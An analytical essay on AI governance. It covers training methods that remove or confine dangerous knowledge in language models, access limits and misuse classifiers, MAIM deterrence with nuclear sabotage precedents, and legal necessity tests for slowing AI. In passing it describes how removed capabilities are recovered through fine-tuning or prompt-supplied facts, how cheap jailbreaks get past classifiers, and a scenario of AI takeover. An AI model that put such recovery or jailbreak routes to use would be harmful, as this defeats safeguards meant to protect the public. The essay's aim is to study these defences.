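### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A language model normally spreads what it learns across the whole network, which makes a single subject hard to cut out afterwards. In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which controls where the knowledge goes during training. (A gradient is the set of adjustments that a piece of training text calls for.) Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version, which works as follows:

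1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject.
2. Text labelled as dangerous may change only the reserved part.
3. While the model learns from text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. Text without a clear label may change everything.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

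The main advantage of gradient routing is that the labels can be incomplete. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the part of the model reserved for the dangerous subject has already begun to specialise in it, so most of what the model learns about that subject from unlabelled documents is stored there too.

Shilov's team trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model retained less biology than models trained on filtered text that performed equally well on other subjects. The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general knowledge.

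*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations of abilities. With filtering, each combination would require its own model.

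Roland's team measured what was left of a removed subject with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = share of its training after which an ordinary model predicted text on the subject equally well

A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 0 means complete ignorance of the subject. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, so GRAM removed more but still left much of the capability in place. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models predict text on any subject partly through a general command of language, which accounts for much of their skill and which removal does not affect. In a separate series with complete labels, the ratio for removed subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which fits that explanation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary.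 It has not used GRAM in any of its products and is not sure it will.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation helps followers copy a stronger model's skills, but it can also fail to pass on a skill hidden in that model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so the imitation had not erased its Korean ability. A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only one.

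A developer can therefore unlearn a skill in the original model and then distil that model into a fresh one, which sees only the outputs and never receives the hidden knowledge. Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee's team also tried damaging the unlearned model partially and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α makes the skill harder to recover but makes the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

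Those results come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. Large developers could check this easily, because many already distil their models to make cheaper versions.

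### How durable the newest methods are

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, trained the model in reverse for one step on some of the removed documents, which made it worse at predicting them. The table compares their result with that of Shilov's team. It shows how many million tokens of retraining a model needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as one from which it had never been removed.

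| Experiment | Parameters | Subject | Unlearning with RMU | Document filtering | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 13 | 85 to 92 | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.15 (on top of filtering) | 0.10 | 2.09 |

Suppression made medical capability about 20 times harder to recover than filtering alone did. The advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in the smallest model. But recovery took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, which is a small obstacle to anyone who can fine-tune a model.

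The two experiments' results for document filtering differ by a factor of more than 800, probably because they measured recovery against different standards. Shilov's comparison model had been trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, the same kind of text as in the test. Glarou and Jaggi's had been trained on medical web pages but was tested on research papers, so the filtered model needed only a little training on research papers to catch up. *Deep Ignorance* measured correct answers to questions instead. It is therefore hard to tell from a claim that removal is 20 times more durable how much effort recovery would take in practice, and a law that required durable removal would have to specify the test.

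In all these experiments, keeping knowledge out during training worked much better than hiding it afterwards. None established the lasting loss of the capability that would count as success against a capable adversary. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

### Facts from the prompt or a search

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did badly on the questions alone but well when they could read the summary. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using the summaries in this way. But no defence they tested worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied a text in the prompt. The review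 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same weakness in any model that can search online.

O'Brien's team points out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good argument when the danger lies in a single fact, but it is weaker when the hard part is finding, combining and applying material from many sources, which AI agents are increasingly good at. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous information is hard to find.

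The weakness can also be useful, because a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could give approved researchers access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

### When useful and dangerous skills overlap

Removal works best on knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour. O'Brien's team suggests this is because precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

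Even in biology, removing dangerous knowledge also removes some useful knowledge, because making a vaccine and making a weapon draw on some of the same research. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose about a seventh as much as the loss on correct answers to medical questions. That side effect may be acceptable in a general chatbot but not in one that biologists use.

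Models can also learn about a subject from small amounts of training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French because a few of its English training documents contained French phrases. *Open Technical Problems* therefore asks whether a dangerous skill could emerge from training data that a filter had correctly approved.

Attempts to remove a dangerous capability are most likely to fail in cybersecurity. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it first, which takes a general understanding of code. Anthropic's Opus 5 surpassed the older Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity tasks even though the company did not specifically train it for them. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general improvement, which filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would not have prevented.

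Finding software flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5, Anthropic's stronger hacking model, but is considerably worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic attributes this to its decision not to train the model on offensive tasks. If so, a developer can delay the most dangerous part of the skill by not teaching it, although general progress will probably narrow the gap. Anthropic went further with the earlier Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" its hacking ability. That model was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much of the difference came from the experiment.

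### Which aims removal can serve

Removing a dangerous capability from one model can reduce misuse of that model. This is particularly valuable when the model's weights are public or might be stolen, because refusal training and monitoring offer little protection in those cases.

Removing a dangerous capability from a model limits what that model can do, but it does much less to limit public access to the capability, because another developer's open-weight model may still have it. If a company releases an open-weight model without dangerous virology capabilities, and a rival releases an equally capable one with them four months later, the removal has delayed public access to them by four months. Every developer could afford to filter its training data, but the delay ends if even one releases a comparable open-weight model without doing so.

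Removal is also no way to slow AI development in general. Suppose a developer accepts the 6% compute cost that Shilov's team measured. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the developer makes up for this in

ln(1.06) / ln(6) ≈ 0.03 years, or about 12 days

Development stays about 12 days behind where it would have been, and the lag doesn't grow. Removing capabilities would slow development only if they included the skills that speed up AI research, such as programming and designing experiments. Customers pay for those skills, and a developer could keep an unaltered model for its own researchers.

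### Withholding a capability instead of removing it

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in the model and limit who may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but expected other models to have similar abilities before long, which would make the restriction a head start for defenders.

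Defenders used the model's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The partners could not have used the model to find these flaws if Anthropic had removed the ability. However, the figure counts flaws found, and finding a flaw makes software safer only if someone repairs it.

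A developer can also withhold only part of what a model can do. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic set these classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests than before, which catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work. Opus 5 needs less of this protection because it is worse at building attacks, and Anthropic expects its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often. Weakening a dangerous skill can therefore make a model more useful to ordinary customers.

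Limiting access to a capability preserves more of its benefits than removing it, but depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Rathi and Radford note that people have found jailbreaks that take few resources, even for models protected by classifiers. A thief who copied the weights of a model with access limits would get the full capability, whereas a stolen model trained on filtered data would still lack it.

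GRAM would combine the two approaches, since a company could switch on the cybersecurity module only for approved customers. A jailbreak could not reach a module that is switched off. But the company's servers would still hold every module, so stealing the complete model would be as dangerous as before. The company could safely publish only a copy with the module deleted, and that copy would stay safe only until someone retrained it.

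## Sabotage and limited strikes on AI projects

Filtering, unlearning and limits on access work only if the developer is willing to apply them. A government that fears another state's AI project can't count on that willingness and may consider disabling the project instead. An attack confined to one project is a limited intervention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

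Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence might gain power over every other state or lose control of the AI. Its rivals would want to prevent both, and could respond with anything from covert cyberattacks on the project to physical strikes on data centres.

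Deterrence works best when nobody has to carry out the threat. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to start, provided that four premises hold:

1. Rivals can see the project in time.
2. An attack on it would work.
3. The damage would last.
4. Retaliation would stay limited.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics in AI Frontiers, focuses on why a state would attack. It argues that a rival with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop "superweapons" and even undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. But a strong motive doesn't make an attack effective, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM would hold.

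### Seeing the project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. During the Cold War, each side could count most of the other's missiles, but a satellite that finds a data centre can't show what its chips are computing. Knowing the size of a training run wouldn't be enough either, since some recent frontier models came from fairly modest runs. Even METR's investigators, who worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission, could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up, and spies would probably know less.

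Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this uncertainty through clearer communication between governments and through inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI. This is reasonable, but it makes the deterrent depend on cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. A simple game shows when this objection holds. Suppose that one state chooses whether to race for superintelligence, and its rival chooses whether to attack. If neither can see the other's choice, no pair of definite choices is stable:

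- If the first state races, the rival wants to attack.
- If the rival is going to attack, the first state would rather not waste money on racing.
- If the first state isn't racing, the rival would rather not attack.
- If the rival isn't going to attack, the first state wants to race.

In the only equilibrium, both sides choose partly at random, so the rival sometimes attacks the first state when it isn't racing. But if the rival can reliably see whether the first state is racing before deciding, "attack only if they race" is a stable policy, and the first state does best by not racing. The objection is therefore much stronger if rivals can't detect a project in time.

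The reply published by AI Frontiers argues that the attempt to build superintelligence is itself what raises tensions, since a rival could consider it an act of war. That may be right, in which case rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the risk of an attack. But the argument doesn't show that openly threatening to attack makes mistakes less likely.

### How reliable the threat must be

Suppose a government would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if a rival wrecked it. If p is the chance that the rival would wreck it, the threat deters the government when

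p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L)

If a government's possible gain from an AI project equals its possible loss, any chance of loss above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times as large as the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Even if each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%. That would deter a government only if its possible gain were less than about twice its possible loss. Rivals have a reason to attack because the possible gain is enormous, but this also gives the government building the AI a reason to take the risk.

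The prospect of a wider war raises L and strengthens the deterrent. But the rival would also suffer in a wider war, so it may be less willing to carry out its threat.

The attack must also hit enough of the project's sites. A single training run needs only a small share of a large country's chips, as RAND noted about export controls, so a developer that loses one data centre may be able to continue in another. A government could also build its sites underground, but this would be slow and expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it could save a project. A first attack could therefore plausibly succeed. Nuclear history offers more evidence on whether it would delay the project for long.

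### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and supporters of the raid have said it delayed an Iraqi bomb by 10 to 15 years.

That figure depends on what the reactor would have done otherwise. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium it would probably have produced each year: 1 kg (the CIA), 2 kg (the Iraqis), 4 kg (the French) and 8 kg (the Israelis). The most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed at least eight months on the Israeli estimate and at least five years on the CIA's. Making enough plutonium for one bomb also required some 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods, which Iraq would have had to hide from the French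 technicians who worked at the site every day. France also controlled the fuel supply. Reiter concludes that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb.

The raid changed Iraq's intentions. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) reconstructs the programme from new Iraqi sources. Before the attack, Saddam Hussein had not secured the basic organisation or budget for a weapon, and Braut-Hegghammer calls Iraq's efforts "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*). The attack gave Iraqi scientists who wanted a bomb the chance to persuade him to pursue one. It triggered a new, secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

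The usual figures for this growth come from Reiter, who took them from two Iraqi nuclear scientists, Jafar Dhia Jafar and Khidhir Hamza. They show the programme growing from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The exact numbers are doubtful because former colleagues and a weapons inspector have accused Hamza of exaggerating, but other evidence supports the general picture. Saddam released Jafar from prison three months after the raid and later put him in charge of the programme.

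Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never got the bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter examines, argues that enrichment presented problems that a plutonium programme would have avoided. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, adds that events after the strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 delayed both programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. But the most important of those events in Iraq was its invasion of Kuwait, which led to war and to inspectors dismantling the programme. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded.

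The US State Department foresaw much of this within ten weeks of the raid. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021) quotes the department's assessment that the bombing had "set back temporarily" Iraq's research but might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon.

Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, report Braut-Hegghammer's warning that Iraq's situation was unique, so that case alone doesn't establish a rule. Her policy brief, Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state with little infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding suppliers. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to insist on rebuilding.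 She expects attacks to be least useful against the most advanced states, and in AI those include the United States and China.

### Stuxnet

Covert sabotage might avoid provoking such a reaction. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran's engineers at first thought the failures were ordinary faults.

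The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in December 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. *Countdown to Zero Day*, a history of the operation by the journalist Kim Zetter, gives an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges replaced within a few months. The worm did not cause every replacement, because the centrifuges were fragile and Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year.

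Estimates of the time gained vary even more. The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts, some in the government, were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period of the attacks, and that discovering Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing the country's weaknesses. Both views could be right if enrichment would have grown even faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can observe that. The production record makes a two-year setback hard to believe, though a delay of several months remains plausible.

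Sabotage of a training run could be easier to undo than damage to centrifuges, which have to be replaced if they break. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier copy once they find a fault. They would then lose the time since the last sound copy, plus the time it takes to find the problem and trust the system again. An unnoticed fault could do much more damage. But as with Stuxnet, the attacker's advantage would shrink once the sabotage was discovered.

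### Iran, June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States joined. Official estimates in the following weeks differed widely:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked to the press | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some enrichment could resume within months |
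| Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| CIA director | Years to rebuild the main sites |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

The estimates partly measure different things. Iran might restart a few centrifuges within months but need years to rebuild a whole plant. If enough enriched uranium survived, it might build a weapon without rebuilding the plant.

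The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* had expected less damage from Israel's first strikes, which it described as setting Iran back "only slightly and likely temporarily". It had noted that Israel couldn't reach the deeply buried plant at Fordow without American help, which the United States later provided.

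But most of the uranium Iran had already enriched seems to have survived. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. According to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), the IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact. Much of it had been stored in tunnels at Isfahan that apparently escaped destruction.

The attack also made the programme harder to monitor. Inspectors had been visiting Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily, but by November 2025 they had lost track of the stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). A year later, Iran still hadn't let them return to any of the bombed sites, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant the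 day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Nobody outside Iran can therefore say how long the delay is. The attackers evidently thought it was too short. Eight months later they started a second war, which President Trump has repeatedly said was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were attacked again. If each attack gains only a limited delay, a policy of limited strikes may require repeated attacks, with less reliable information each time.

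### Iranian strikes on data centres

Iran also attacked data centres during the second war. In early March 2026, its drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain. Data centres are massive and hard to hide, as the IT professor Mike Chapple points out in the Associated Press's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Their guards and fences are designed to keep out intruders and aren't meant to stop missiles.

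The immediate disruption was local. AWS divides its network into 39 regions, each with at least three separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. Chapple says that losing one data centre has little effect on Amazon's operations, but that losing several in the same group could leave too little capacity. In Bahrain, more than one group was damaged, and the whole region went offline in April.

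The buildings were out of use for more than six months. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three groups in the Emirates (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Data with a copy elsewhere survived, and most customers had already moved to other locations, using backups where they had them.

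These were ordinary cloud facilities. Data centres for AI tend to be far larger, which makes them easier targets, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The strikes may have slowed new construction too. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but hadn't signed a lease six months after the attacks. Officials there have considered building data centres underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plants.

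### What survives an attack

The nuclear comparison holds well for buildings and machines. A large data centre, like a reactor, is expensive, visible and slow to replace. It fails for what those machines produce:

| | Nuclear weapons programme | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Costly machines | Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres and chips |
| What they produce | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Model weights and better methods |
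| Can the owner copy the product? | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Input needed for the same result some years later | About as much as before | Much less, as methods improve |

A trained AI model is easier to protect from an attack than uranium, which Iran could save by keeping it in a tunnel. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. If the attack comes after training has finished, the developer can run a surviving copy on whatever chips remain. Researchers also keep their code and knowledge. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer that rebuilds a year after an attack needs only a sixth of the original compute to repeat the run.

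An attack can still cause a considerable delay, because developers need chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Suppose it destroys nine-tenths of a country's research compute, which then grows fourfold a year, as before. Regaining the old level takes

ln(10) / ln(4) ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

If the attack destroys only half, recovery takes six months. Replacement would probably be slower for China than for the United States, because China still relies heavily on American chips, and export controls would restrict new purchases. A Chinese attack would have to do more damage to cause the same delay, so MAIM may not be fully mutual.

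An attack could speed up AI development in the country attacked if that country reacts as Braut-Hegghammer found Iraq did. Suppose the attack leaves the country with a tenth of its research compute, and it responds by increasing that compute eightfold a year instead of fourfold. It catches up with its original path after ln(10) / ln(2), or about 3.3 years, then moves ahead of it. The attack would delay milestones due within those 3.3 years and bring later ones forward. Governments may have less room to increase their effort than Saddam had, because the AI race is already so intense, but state funding and pooled chips could still speed up work that private companies had been doing separately.

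An attack may also drive research into secret sites. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* describes how the Osirak raid led Iraq to continue its nuclear programme in secret. Reiter adds that Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while the new work went on elsewhere. A hidden AI project would be harder to inspect and to attack again, which undermines the assumption that rivals can detect such a project in time.

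### Whether retaliation would stay limited

Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and did not strike back at Israel. Iran did retaliate in 2026, firing more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates, which hosted American bases. The data centres were among the targets. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do. These cases therefore give little reason to expect restraint after a strike on American or Chinese soil.

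Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, developing cyberattacks that can disable a project without bombs, and building data centres far from cities. These measures could reduce deaths and the chance of misunderstanding. But a government that believed its rival had destroyed its best hope of security might not care how few people had died. An attack would also harm other customers who relied on the same data centres, which bears on whether it is proportionate.

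Covert sabotage is less likely than an open strike to start a war, but its secrecy makes it a weaker warning. The just war tradition requires a reasonable prospect of success. This requirement is hardest to meet for physical strikes, because they must gain enough time to justify the risk of a much larger conflict.

### Mutual vulnerability in *AI 2040*

A treaty could use the same vulnerability. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government could destroy the other's compute, which gives both a reason to keep the deal. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction.

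This version answers some of the objections to MAIM. The two governments have agreed on what is forbidden, so neither has to guess whether the other has crossed an undeclared line. An attack would also do more lasting damage than it would today. In the scenario, progress comes mainly from adding compute, and the governments deliberately slow the search for better algorithms, so researchers are less able to make up for lost compute with new methods.

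The same design makes an unexpected discovery more dangerous. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement object that someone might find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One reader would restrict the publication of AI research to prevent this. Kokotajlo sees some benefit in that but thinks it would harm public understanding of the risks, and the plan requires the ideas to be public. Another reader points out that secrecy wouldn't stop the two governments, which could probably build larger hidden projects than anyone else and run such an algorithm without the other knowing.

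As long as AI progress depends on huge data centres, a small hidden project gives its owner little advantage, and the threat to destroy the visible centres remains effective. If a discovery removed that dependence, either of two rival governments could lose all its large data centres and still have what it needed to make progress.

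## Necessity: whether a milder measure would do

A restriction on AI development is necessary only if no less harmful measure would achieve the same aim. This requirement applies to caps, delays and chip controls as well as to bombing a data centre, which is one of the harshest ways to slow an AI project. Courts and moral philosophers have developed separate versions of the requirement, but in both, whether a measure is necessary depends on how well the milder alternative would work.

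### The least restrictive means

A government that limits a basic right often has to convince a court that no less restrictive measure would serve its purpose as well. Lawyers call this the least restrictive means test. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered a law that set fines and prison sentences for commercial websites that let children see sexual material. Parents could already install filtering software, and the Court kept the law from taking effect because the government had not shown that filters would work less well. Filters might work better, since they also block foreign websites, which American prosecutors can't easily reach.

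In 2017 the UK Supreme Court applied a similar test to a Scottish law that set a minimum price for alcohol. Whisky producers argued that a higher tax would interfere less with trade. The court upheld the law because a tax would do less to target cheap, strong drinks.

Under a strict reading, the legal test lets a government choose a much harsher measure that works only slightly better than a milder one. Philosophers who write about self-defence have tried to rule that out.

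### Necessity in self-defence

Seth Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), compares options by both the harm they can be expected to do and their chance of success. A defensive act is necessary if, compared with every less harmful option,

extra expected harm the act does ≤ extra expected harm it prevents

Lazar weights the harms morally, so an injury to a murderer counts for less than the same injury to a bystander. He also judges the act by the evidence the defender had, not by how things turned out.

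Suppose a woman can push an attacker away, which has a 50% chance of saving her life, or break his arm, which has a 90% chance. Compared with pushing him, breaking his arm lowers her risk of death by 40 percentage points. That surely justifies the injury, so she has no duty to choose the milder push. If the push had an 89% chance of saving her, breaking his arm would lower her risk by only one point, and the injury would be much harder to justify.

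A restriction that burdens people without slowing or preventing anything fails the necessity test, however grave the danger, because doing nothing would protect people equally well and do less harm. The test is stricter for AI laws than for self-defence, because most of the people who bear the burden threatened nobody, and harm to them counts in full.

### How the aim changes the answer

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A law would then limit the share that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is milder, but Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation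 of AI research by only about two months. The waiting period therefore couldn't replace the cap if legislators need a year, but the cap would fail the necessity test if they need only two months, for example to finish a monitoring system.

How likely a measure is to pass also matters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. But they consider the two so close in value that campaigners should back whichever is significantly more feasible.

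*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) directly compares a milder measure with one that also restricts capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator who wants more safety research can take compute from either of the other two uses. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

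In this model, slowing capability research is hardly necessary. But Gan's regulator also faces a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the long delays that advocates of a slowdown want. And by Lazar's rule, even one point could justify considerable harm if the catastrophe is bad enough.

### Restricting risk or restricting compute

The main dispute about necessity is between people who would restrict only what an assessment finds too dangerous and people who would limit compute because an auditor can count it. Amodei takes the first position. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes this as a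 checkpoint system that would require evidence of specific safety properties. If the assessments work, this is the milder approach, because a harmless model would face no restriction.

His colleagues at Anthropic add that compute is a poor guide to danger. Sam McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, IT之家 reports. This is a good objection to caps on single training runs, which become less effective as methods improve. It is weaker against a limit on all research compute, since McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI development. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute thresholds as an imperfect way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. This suggests a compromise in which an assessor decides which of those models to restrict.

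In August 2026 the AI Futures Project largely agreed with Amodei about the ideal policy. It preferred a well-run limit on each company's risk to its own proposal for minimum shares of compute. A limit on compute treats careful and careless companies alike, while a risk limit rewards a company for using safer methods, even ones that need ten times more compute, and for withdrawing a model it catches misbehaving.

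The group gives a numerical example of how much danger such a limit might still allow. In it, assessors expect an 18-month race from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group translates this into an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% rate may also be too high to keep the total at 40%, because three companies at that rate would reach it in about 17 months, and a slowed race would last longer.

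The group also warned that assessors who focus on near-term risk could undervalue long-term safety research and underestimate the danger that rivals will copy a company's models. It recommended starting with simpler rules and moving to a risk limit later.

### The case against safety cases now

By November some companies and researchers wanted to start with the risk-based approach, and the group replied with Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Under the proposal Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is acceptably safe before deploying it, and must stop development if they aren't convinced.

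One of Westover's two main objections is that blocking dangerous deployments doesn't address other dangers. For example, thieves could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model themselves, even if the company never deployed one. This objection applies less to Amodei's version, which would also let the government block training and internal use and would require companies to assess their security when training begins. Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

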